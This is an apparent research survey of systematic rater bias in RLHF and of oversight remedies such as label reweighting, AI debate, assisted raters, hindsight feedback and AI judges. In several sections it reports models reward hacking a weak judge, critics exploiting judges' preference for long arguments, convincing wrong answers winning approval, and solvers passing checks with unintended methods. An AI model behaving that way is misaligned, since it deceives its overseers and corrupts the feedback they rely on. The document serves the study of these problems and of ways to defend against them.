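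They also prove a reassuring result. Suppose that the logarithm of each choice's probability curves downwards, with a curvature of at least c, as the reward changes. This rules out, for example, someone who turns from vanilla to chocolate as chocolate gets better and then back to vanilla as it gets better still. In that case,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The Bradley-Terry formula meets this condition if no choice is close to certain. If all probabilities are between 10% and 90%, c is 0.09. If raters choose an answer 62% of the time but the model would predict 60% with the correct reward, the divergence is about 0.0008. With plentiful data, the error in the reward gap is then at most 0.14, and the actual error in this example is 0.08.

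Hong and colleagues tested how the accuracy of a model of human behaviour affects the accuracy of the reward inferred from it. They used simulated biases and ten people who steered a spacecraft in a computer game. The unknown reward was the location of the landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made their model closer to how the players actually behaved, the inferred location became more accurate, with no sudden failures.

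These results assume that perfect knowledge of the planner would identify the reward, so they don't resolve Armstrong and Mindermann's objection. They show that a better model of raters should usually help, once other evidence has distinguished bias from preference. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) later established exactly how far people's behaviour can depart from several standard models before the inferred reward becomes faulty.

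### Measuring a bias with a designed signal

A sender who knows the truth can also design messages to measure a receiver's bias. *Bias Detection via Signaling* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) does this for the evidence weight w in the linear model of slow updating.

In the running example, the developer can test whether w is above or below 0.7 by making convincing answers right 58.6% of the time. A rater with w = 0.7 is then 50% confident in them, so a rater who approves one must have a w of at least 0.7, and a rater who rejects one must have a w of at most 0.7. Every rater rejects flawed answers, so the developer learns nothing about w until a convincing answer comes up.

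| Value of w to test | Share of convincing answers that are right | Answers needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 58.6% | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 2.3 |
| 0.3 | 96.7% | 3.2 |

The test stops working below about 0.29, where no single message can win approval. Chen and colleagues prove that no method, even one that adapts to earlier responses, can test a single value faster. Repeating the test with new values narrows the range for w.

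Giving raters more verdicts to choose from can make every answer informative. Suppose raters can also flag an answer as almost certainly wrong, and do so when they are at most 15% confident in it. The developer could then show only two kinds of answer, convincing ones that are right 58.6% of the time and doubtful ones that are right 8.6% of the time. Both kinds would put a rater with w = 0.7 on the borderline between two verdicts, so a single answer would be enough.

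The test assumes that the developer knows the rater's prior and standard for approval. A Bayesian who needs 58.6% confidence to approve would respond just like a slow updater with w = 0.7 who needs 50%. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, since a strict standard is a preference and slow updating is a bias. Chen and colleagues conjecture that testing becomes impossible if raters' priors and preferences both differ in unknown ways.

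Changing the share of right answers can distinguish these two raters, as long as each keeps the same standard and knows the new share. If 40% of answers were right, the strict Bayesian would still require 58.6%, but the slow updater would require 54.3%.

Real raters also make random errors and rarely know the signalling scheme, so a developer would need many more answers than the table suggests. A persuader can use the same measurement, as in Pan and colleagues' method, which learns w to win more approvals.

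### Giving suspect labels less weight

Instead of measuring each rater's bias, a developer can try to identify the labels that a bias has probably affected. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this by adding a consistency parameter, β, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

probability that the rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

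With β = 1 this is the usual formula, and with β = 0 the rater chooses at random. Developers normally use one value for every comparison. Horter and colleagues have an AI judge estimate D, the chance that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and set β for each comparison accordingly. On the larger of their two datasets, they used

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−30 × (0.4 − D)))

β is 0.95 when D is 0.3 but only 0.05 when D is 0.5. At the start of reward-model training, when both answers have the same score, each label pushes the scores apart in proportion to its β. One trusted label can therefore outweigh three suspect ones, whose β values add up to 0.15.

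Both datasets consist of questions designed to provoke biases. One well-known example describes Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. BRU has 205 questions about eight biases, and CogBias has about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases, after the researchers removed those about stereotypes.

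Horter and colleagues reduced each question to a sound answer and a biased one, then created four labels for it, three favouring the biased answer and one favouring the sound one. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter language model. The table shows how often the trained model chose the sound answer on new CogBias questions, for this mixture of labels and others. Before training, the model chose the sound answer 42.4% of the time.

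| Biased labels for each sound label | β fixed at 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With β fixed, training turned a three-to-one majority of biased labels into near-certainty. This fits the theory of magnification, since the drift penalty's weight of 0.04 corresponds to an optimization strength of 25.

On BRU, the new method reached 49.2%, compared with about 10% when β was fixed. This was 8.3 points higher than the untrained model, but with only 21 test questions the difference was not statistically significant. The method also raised a second language model's CogBias score from 45.8% to 60.0%. It did not significantly change the first model's score on a general test of truthfulness.

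The method works only if it treats sound and biased labels differently. Models trained with β lowered to 0.1 or 0.5 for every label did about as badly as those with β = 1, because a reward model can fit the same labels by widening the gap between its scores. A three-to-one majority implies a gap of 1.1 when β is 1 and 11 when β is 0.1. Setting β according to whether the question invited a bias, regardless of the rater's choice, also failed on BRU, scoring 9.4%.

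### What the judge has to know

Horter and colleagues constructed the biased labels themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how well a judge would recognise biases in labels from real raters. The biases were well known, each question had a clearly sound answer, and the model only had to choose A or B. A rater's slight preference for a confident tone in a long answer would be much harder to detect.

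The results depended largely on the judge's accuracy. For BRU the researchers used GPT-5.2 Thinking, which gave the biased answer the higher D in 98% of pairs. For CogBias they used a small open model, which did so in 82%. Compared with training at a fixed β, results improved by over 80 percentage points on the 21 biases that the small model recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point on four that it recognised less than 55% of the time.

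The small judge reached 82% only with the help of examples whose correct answers were known. For some biases, it regularly mistook the sound answer for the biased one, so the researchers used 20 of these examples per bias to identify those biases and reverse the judge's scores for them. They also used known answers to choose the formula's threshold and steepness. The method therefore relies on the kind of outside information that Armstrong and Mindermann argue is necessary.

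Horter and colleagues also tested the method with a worse judge by adding random noise to the judge's scores until it was right only 57% of the time. On average, the method's correct adjustments to β were still larger than its mistaken ones. But they didn't retrain a model with the noisy scores, and random noise is a mild test. A judge that shared the raters' bias would lower β for the sound labels and raise it for the biased ones. This is a risk for sycophancy, which AI judges favoured more than people did in tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues.

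The judge can also be wrong about what a rater wants. A rater who prefers a warm answer may simply like warmth, and a developer who discounts that label replaces the rater's taste with the judge's opinion. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism, but say they apply the method only where psychologists have long documented less rational choices.

### Auditing shifts in raters' state

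Raters' working conditions may provide clues to their biases that don't depend on judging their answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that strain leads raters to favour immediate emotional validation. Raters could carry this strain over from other work, such as moderating violent content, or become distressed by the conversations they are rating.

Developers seldom record how raters feel, so the proposed audit instead measures the share of distressing prompts a rater has recently seen, the length of the session and the gaps between judgments. The hypothesis loses support if preferences stay stable as distressing material accumulates, and gains support if they drift and the drift remains after accounting for the topic, the model being rated and changes in instructions.

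Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also make predictions that outsiders could test on finished models. If strained raters influenced training, a model should offer distressed users more validation and take longer to redirect them, but answer neutral questions as before. A general preference for warmth should affect all topics about equally. A change limited to distress would still be weak evidence about raters, since a company might deliberately train a model to respond this way.

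Nobody has yet reported results from the proposed audit. The strongest test would assign distressing material at random and compare the same raters' judgments before and after seeing it. This could show that strain changes ratings, even if nobody knows the right answers, but not which ratings are better, because distressed raters might notice something about supportive answers that calm raters miss. Treating the calm ratings as correct therefore requires another assumption that the data can't justify.

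### Why downweighting can't supply a correct answer

Giving suspect labels less weight reduces their influence but doesn't supply the right answer. In the experiment by Horter and colleagues, every question kept at least one sound label, and the method made that label count for more. If all four labels favoured the biased answer, lowering β to 0.05 would slow the reward model's drift towards that answer, but no label would counter it. Deleting all four would leave the language model with only its earlier training and what it learned from other questions.

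This is likely to happen with errors that raters can't see. If an answer contains an invented quotation and no rater has the source, all of them may approve it. An AI judge might flag their labels as suspect, but without the source it can't determine which answer is right. Filtering out inconsistent annotators can't determine this either, because it only removes labels. The agreement penalty proposed by Shapira and colleagues also doesn't teach the model which beliefs are false.

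Subtracting a measured bias can reverse a majority, as when it turned 62% support for the agreeing answer into 40%. This was possible because the questions with known answers showed how much of the support came from agreement alone. But the corrected result still depends on raters having noticed something wrong with the answer. If they couldn't tell the right answer from the wrong one at all, subtracting the bias would leave an even split.

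A developer could also reverse suspect labels instead of downweighting them. When one of two answers is right, a judge that correctly identifies the biased answer 82% of the time would produce labels that are right 82% of the time. But those labels would come from the judge, not the raters, and would contain the judge's biases. If both answers were wrong, reversing the label would only reward a different error.

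## Changing how answers are evaluated

Correcting ratings afterwards can't recover what raters never noticed. A developer can instead change what raters see and do before they judge, or replace the raters with AI judges or automatic checks. Each reduces some biases but leaves others unchanged or makes them worse.

### Debate as competition between senders

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge decides which is right. In the persuasion model, debate adds a second sender whose goal is the opposite of the first's.

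In the running example, the model makes 30 of its 70 wrong answers look convincing, and a Bayesian rater approves 60 answers, half of which are right. Suppose a critic who is rewarded for rejections can reveal anything about the answers. The critic reveals that one convincing answer is right. Only 29 of the other 59 are right, so the rater's estimate of the chance that each is right falls to 49%, and she rejects them all. The model can regain approval for 58 of them by revealing that one is wrong, which brings her estimate for the rest back to 50%. Each side keeps gaining by revealing a little more until nothing is hidden, and the rater judges all 100 answers correctly.

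In work published in 2017, Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica identified when this argument holds in general. Competing senders never reveal less than they would if they colluded, as long as each can always add any available information to what the others reveal. A critic who can't check the model's sources doesn't meet this condition. The senders also need different goals. If two models are both rewarded for approval, neither gains by revealing information that would reduce the 60 approvals.

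*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) applies the theory to several AI systems whose aims differ from the user's. It assumes that these differences roughly cancel out under some weighting. If every system had learned to flatter users, that shared tendency would not cancel out. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye tested people in a laboratory and found that two opposed senders revealed more in total than one.

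### Biases that survive competition

Competition can remove the effect of a bias that distorts only inconclusive evidence. In the running example, a rater with a prior exponent of 0.5 approves 76 answers when there is a single sender, including 46 wrong ones. With a critic who can reveal everything, she approves only the 30 right ones, because she still draws the correct conclusion from proof. But revealing everything isn't enough for a rater with an evidence weight of 0.25, or a confirmation pull of 0.6 against the model's corrections, because she rejects right answers even after a single conclusive message.

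Repeated arguments also remain a problem in debate. If a rater counts each statement of a reason as new evidence, the debater who repeats more has an advantage. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a post about a paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, warns that debate may fail because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

Competition can even suppress information if raters share a bias towards explanations that overfit the data. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study receivers who believe whichever explanation makes the known data most probable. Suppose a rater is 70% sure that a program works, and then it fails a test. If the test actually fails 10% of working programs and 80% of broken ones, the failure had a probability of 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 31%, and should lower the rater's belief to 23%. But a debater claims that the test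 fails every program. The rater accepts this explanation because it makes the failure certain, and stays at 70% because a test that every program fails gives no evidence about this one. No rival explanation can fit better than one that makes the data certain. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competition therefore tends to neutralise the data.

Debate also gives raters more to read. Suppose a rater will read 100 answers only if doing so gives her at least 20 more correct verdicts. She gets 70 right by rejecting everything, so, as in the earlier model of an inattentive receiver, a single AI must be honest enough to raise that to 90. If the critic's replies take as much effort to read as the answers, and she must read both sides or neither, she needs 40 more correct verdicts. Even full revelation would add only 30, so she rejects everything and still gets 70 right.

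High attention costs can strengthen competition rather than weaken it, as in the model by Jain and Whitmeyer described earlier, but with small costs the two senders still don't reveal everything.

### Debate with judges who hold strong beliefs

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on people with firm opinions about COVID-19. The judges, selected from 650 candidates, were 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. They decided whether factual claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical ones, before and after one of two kinds of session. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds. In a consultancy, one copy argued for a side chosen at random. The AI systems could cite reference sources, and the judges could ask questions. The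 results cover 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Accuracy before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Mainstream | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Sceptical | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |

The abstract reports improvements of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones. These figures are the differences in final accuracy between debate and consultancy, and the second is not statistically significant. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. About half of the 15-point gap arose because mainstream judges became less accurate after consultancy. When a mainstream judge started with the right answer and a consultant argued for a wrong one, the judge kept the right answer only 39.5% of the time.

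Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic than consultancy did. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who knew nothing and always claimed 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

The study is better evidence that debate protects people from a persuasive adviser than that it corrects their prior beliefs. The sceptics started out almost as accurate as the mainstream judges, so their general views had caused few extra errors on these claims.

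Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, looked for a stronger effect of prior belief. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half of the judges in each condition to start with a false general belief about the topic. The 507 participants each took part in only one session. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each made three arguments of up to 100 words.

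Debate significantly raised accuracy, from 41.3% to 57.6% (consistent with 38 and 53 correct answers out of 92), while consultancy left it about the same, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started below chance, so even random second answers would probably have improved its score, and 92 people guessing would get 53 or more right about 9% of the time. The result suggests that debate can correct false beliefs, but the judges still answered more than 40% of the questions wrong after debate.

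### Training against a critic

A trained debater might learn to exploit judges in ways that an untrained one does not. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI model as the judge. In the baseline, the judge read each solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. In debate, a critic first argued that the solution was wrong. The same model played both solver and critic, and the critic gained whatever reward the solver lost.

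In the baseline, the solver learned to win approval for wrong solutions, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With debate, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed about the same, and the solver's accuracy did not decline after peaking at 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

The critic learned to exploit the judge's preference for longer arguments. In early runs, its criticisms grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting each criticism to 150 words, which also prevents a critic from explaining a complicated error properly. They think that without such restrictions, debate training probably leads models to exploit the judge by default. The experiment used no human judges, so it doesn't show which weaknesses a trained critic would find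 in people.

### A debate that allows for human error

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, UK AI Security Institute, 2025) proposes a way for debate to tolerate systematic human errors. The debate breaks a large question into smaller ones, and people answer some of them. The proposal assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones.

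The critic may choose a rule that rewrites up to a share ε of people's answers. The other debater can then win only with an argument that survives any such rewriting. If ε is 1% and a claim rests on a single human judgment, the critic can rewrite that judgment and win. The claim stands if it has so many separate lines of support that breaking them all would require rewriting more than 1% of the answers.

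This protects against rare errors, even when they all lean the same way, but not against a bias that affects a large share of judgments, such as a general preference for agreement. It also defeats true claims that have only a few lines of support. One reader gave the example of whether a particular computer program ever stops running. The critic could rewrite every answer relevant to that program, because those answers are a tiny fraction of all answers about programs.

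Irving identifies a more serious difficulty, which is that the error rate depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong on only 10,000 of a million ordinary questions, or 1%, but trained debaters could steer the discussion towards exactly those 10,000. Measuring the error rate on the questions that come up in debates would avoid this, but these questions may be very strange, and there is little reason to assume that people rarely get them wrong.

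Choosing ε is also hard when nobody knows the right answers. A reply to the post suggests estimating it by having teams of experts spend longer on some of the questions. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until debates stop producing useful results and then lower it slightly. The reply concedes that this second method sets ε for competitiveness rather than safety.

### AI help for raters

An AI assistant can do part of a rater's work, such as searching for sources. This helps with the rater's limited attention, but the rater can anchor on the assistant's verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025, expanding on Bridgers and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which people checked 1,918 sentences written by Gemini that high-quality raters had already labelled accurate or inaccurate.

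An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for the average person and 80.6% for a majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

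The researchers then gave new groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output for these hard sentences. The table shows the raters' average accuracy.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | significantly below 61.5% |
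| Two opposing arguments, as in a debate | about the same as with no help | about the same as with no help |

Raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its full output, despite several warnings that it could be wrong. When they saw opposing arguments, they may have ignored the help altogether. Only the quoted evidence helped them when the AI was right without hurting them when it was wrong. It saved them the effort of searching but gave them no verdict to anchor on.

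Using evidence-assisted raters for the hard sentences raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because the assisted raters did the task later and many could have done it before. In a further round, unassisted raters had improved enough that combining their votes with the AI's gave 90.3%. By then, showing raters evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate.

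Assistance therefore has to change with the raters' skill. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that this study and a later one covering nine tasks both found that the main limit was the choice of which cases to give people and how to help them, more than people's unaided accuracy.

### Feedback after the consequences

Raters usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. A customer may like a confident recommendation, then discover at home that the product lacks a feature they need. Liang and colleagues propose asking for a rating only after the consequences have occurred or been simulated. *RLHS* (2025) reports that training on this hindsight feedback left users significantly better off than ordinary RLHF did, both in simulations of three advice tasks and in experiments with people, while users remained highly satisfied.

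Hindsight helps most with errors that raters couldn't see and with surface cues such as a confident tone. How well it discourages deception depends on how raters punish what they discover. Suppose a wrong answer earns nothing if it looks flawed and 1 if the rater approves it. If the truth comes out in a share s of cases and the rater then withdraws approval, a convincing wrong answer still earns 1 − s on average. Deception pays unless the truth always comes out. If each discovered falsehood instead costs the model 2, the average is

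(1 − s) − 2s = 1 − 3s

Deception then loses reward once the truth comes out in more than a third of cases.

A simulation can reveal a rater's error only if the simulator is more accurate than the rater on that point. If it relied on the same false medical claim, it would show the patient recovering. *RLHS* also acknowledges that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over several stages. Hindsight can introduce bias as well, because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. When a treatment with a 90% success rate fails, they may blame the model that sensibly recommended it.

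### Time, confidence and discussion

Some remedies don't require AI. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists open problems in reducing systematic human error. Some now have partial answers, but these mostly address how accurately people judge rather than whether a model trained on their judgments improves.

| Open problem | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Does weighting ratings by confidence help? | Slightly more accurate group verdicts in the study by Carro and colleagues |
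| Does pooling several raters' judgments help? | Groups were right on 62.5% of questions after a debate |
| Does discussion before rating help? | No gain: 63.0% before discussion and 62.2% after |
| Does giving raters more time help, if it means fewer ratings? | No direct test among the studies described here |
| Does it help to question the model being judged? | Judges in the study by Rahman and colleagues could do so, but there was no comparison without questions |
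| Does a newer debate design, prover-estimator debate, work with people? | Untested when the agenda appeared |

Giving raters more time should be worth the cost if it reduces a bias they share. In the earlier example, 10,000 raters gave an answer 6 points too many on average, and the random noise in that average was 0.2 points. If each rating took four times as long, the same budget would pay for only 2,500 raters. The noise would double to 0.4 points, but if the extra time halved the bias, the total error would still fall by almost half. Raters can't use extra time to check a source they don't have, and someone with confirmation bias might spend it finding reasons to keep their view.

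Weighting by confidence works if people are more confident when they are right. Carro and colleagues found some evidence that they are. After a debate, 61.3% of all individual judgments were right, compared with 74.0% of those made with at least 75% confidence. But weighting added little. After the debate, weighted votes were right on 65.3% of questions, against 62.5% for ordinary votes. The gap was also 2.8 points before the debate, so nearly all of the improvement came from the debate.

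Weighting votes by confidence can backfire when a bias also makes people confident. Suppose 55 raters spot an error in an answer and are 65% confident, while the answer's assertive tone convinces the other 45, who are 90% confident that it is correct. An ordinary vote gives the right verdict by 55 to 45, but weighting by confidence gives the wrong one by 4,050 to 3,575.

### Replacing people with AI judges

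AI judges don't get tired, and they can be more accurate than crowdworkers, as the fact-checker was. On the COVID-19 claims, AI judges told to adopt the backgrounds and beliefs of particular people were right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. But Wu's test showed that most AI judges switch their verdict when a person objects. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) found that appeals to authority were especially effective.

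Using stronger models as judges reduces some of these biases but doesn't remove them. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the order of two answers changed the verdict in 32% of cases for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and in 12% to 15% for several versions of a stronger model, MiniMax. A measure of bias towards padded answers also fell, from 0.55 to about 0.13. Strong optimization during training could still exploit a preference of that size.

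Adding more AI judges helps less than adding people whose errors are independent. On one test, the correlation between errors in panels of Qwen3 copies was 0.94 to 0.97, so extra copies added very little. Mixing models from different developers did not make the errors independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 confident errors by a judging system called Jev and found that the median verdict of three stronger language models repeated 82 of them.

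Discussion between AI judges can make shared errors worse. Carro and colleagues gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 true or false beliefs and had three of them discuss each debate. When the copies had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Those in the minority tended to give in, whether or not they were right. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in more varied panels, whose seven judges had different personas and were drawn at random from five models.

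Debate helped human judges but had mixed effects on AI judges. Without any beliefs added, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but a small model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger judges probably knew many of the facts already, so debate had less to add.

Another idea is to ask one judge for several estimates and average them, since this can improve people's accuracy. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested this in November 2026 on six model configurations, using tasks on anchoring, hindsight, base rates, combined probabilities and default options. Each model gave either a single estimate or five weighted estimates. In one example, a model's single estimate of the chance that a keen birdwatcher drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club was 2%, and its five estimates averaged 1.9%.

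Jhang specified 45 statistical tests in advance, and 11 confirmed an effect in the predicted direction. Only one effect was larger than the minimum size Jhang had set as meaningful, and it was harmful. Asking for several estimates moved gpt-oss-120b further from the right answer. That answer was 100%, because models were told that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was.

A follow-up experiment compared asking for several estimates with and without weights. Asking for weights increased the average error on base-rate problems by 2.75 percentage points and the difference between answers to two wordings of the same question by 3.88 points. Applying the weights to estimates that a model had already given changed these figures by less than 0.1 points, so the harm came from asking for weights, not from averaging with them. On the arithmetic problems, asking the model to work through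 the calculation in short steps brought the error close to its minimum.

These results fit the earlier distinction between noise and bias. Five estimates written in one reply depend on each other, so an error that affects the first will probably affect the rest. Jhang tested probability judgments, not ratings of answers, but a developer who asked an AI judge for five scores in one reply would have the same reason to doubt them.

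### Checks that need no judgment

When a computer can test an answer, a developer can avoid raters' biases. A program passes or fails a test regardless of how confident its comments sound, and a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, checking final answers gave better results than either AI-judged method.

A check catches only the errors it tests for. In Wen and colleagues' study, incorrect programs passed the simple tests that earned the reward but failed many others. Proof checkers have a similar limit, since they verify a statement without checking that it is the one the developer meant.

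A correct final answer can also hide a poor method. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes models that use bisection, which finds a number by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in, to solve a problem meant to test mathematical analysis. Every step is correct, but the model never uses the skill being tested. This may not matter to someone who only wants the number, but a developer who wants to reward the method needs a judge again, and judges disagree about what counts as a shortcut of this kind. In a sample of 300 solutions, AI judges from the Gemini and Claude families each flagged about 26%, while GPT-5.2 flagged 46%.

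Many tasks have no such check. Kenton and colleagues list summaries of long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values. Bowkis and colleagues add much of the research on making AI systems safe, where the criteria for good work are unclear and human judgment is systematically flawed. Splitting such a task could make some of its parts checkable. For example, a computer can confirm that every quotation in a summary appears in the source, but someone still has to decide whether the summary leaves out anything important. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, researchers don't yet know which tasks they can usefully divide, or how to make sure that judging the parts amounts to judging the whole.
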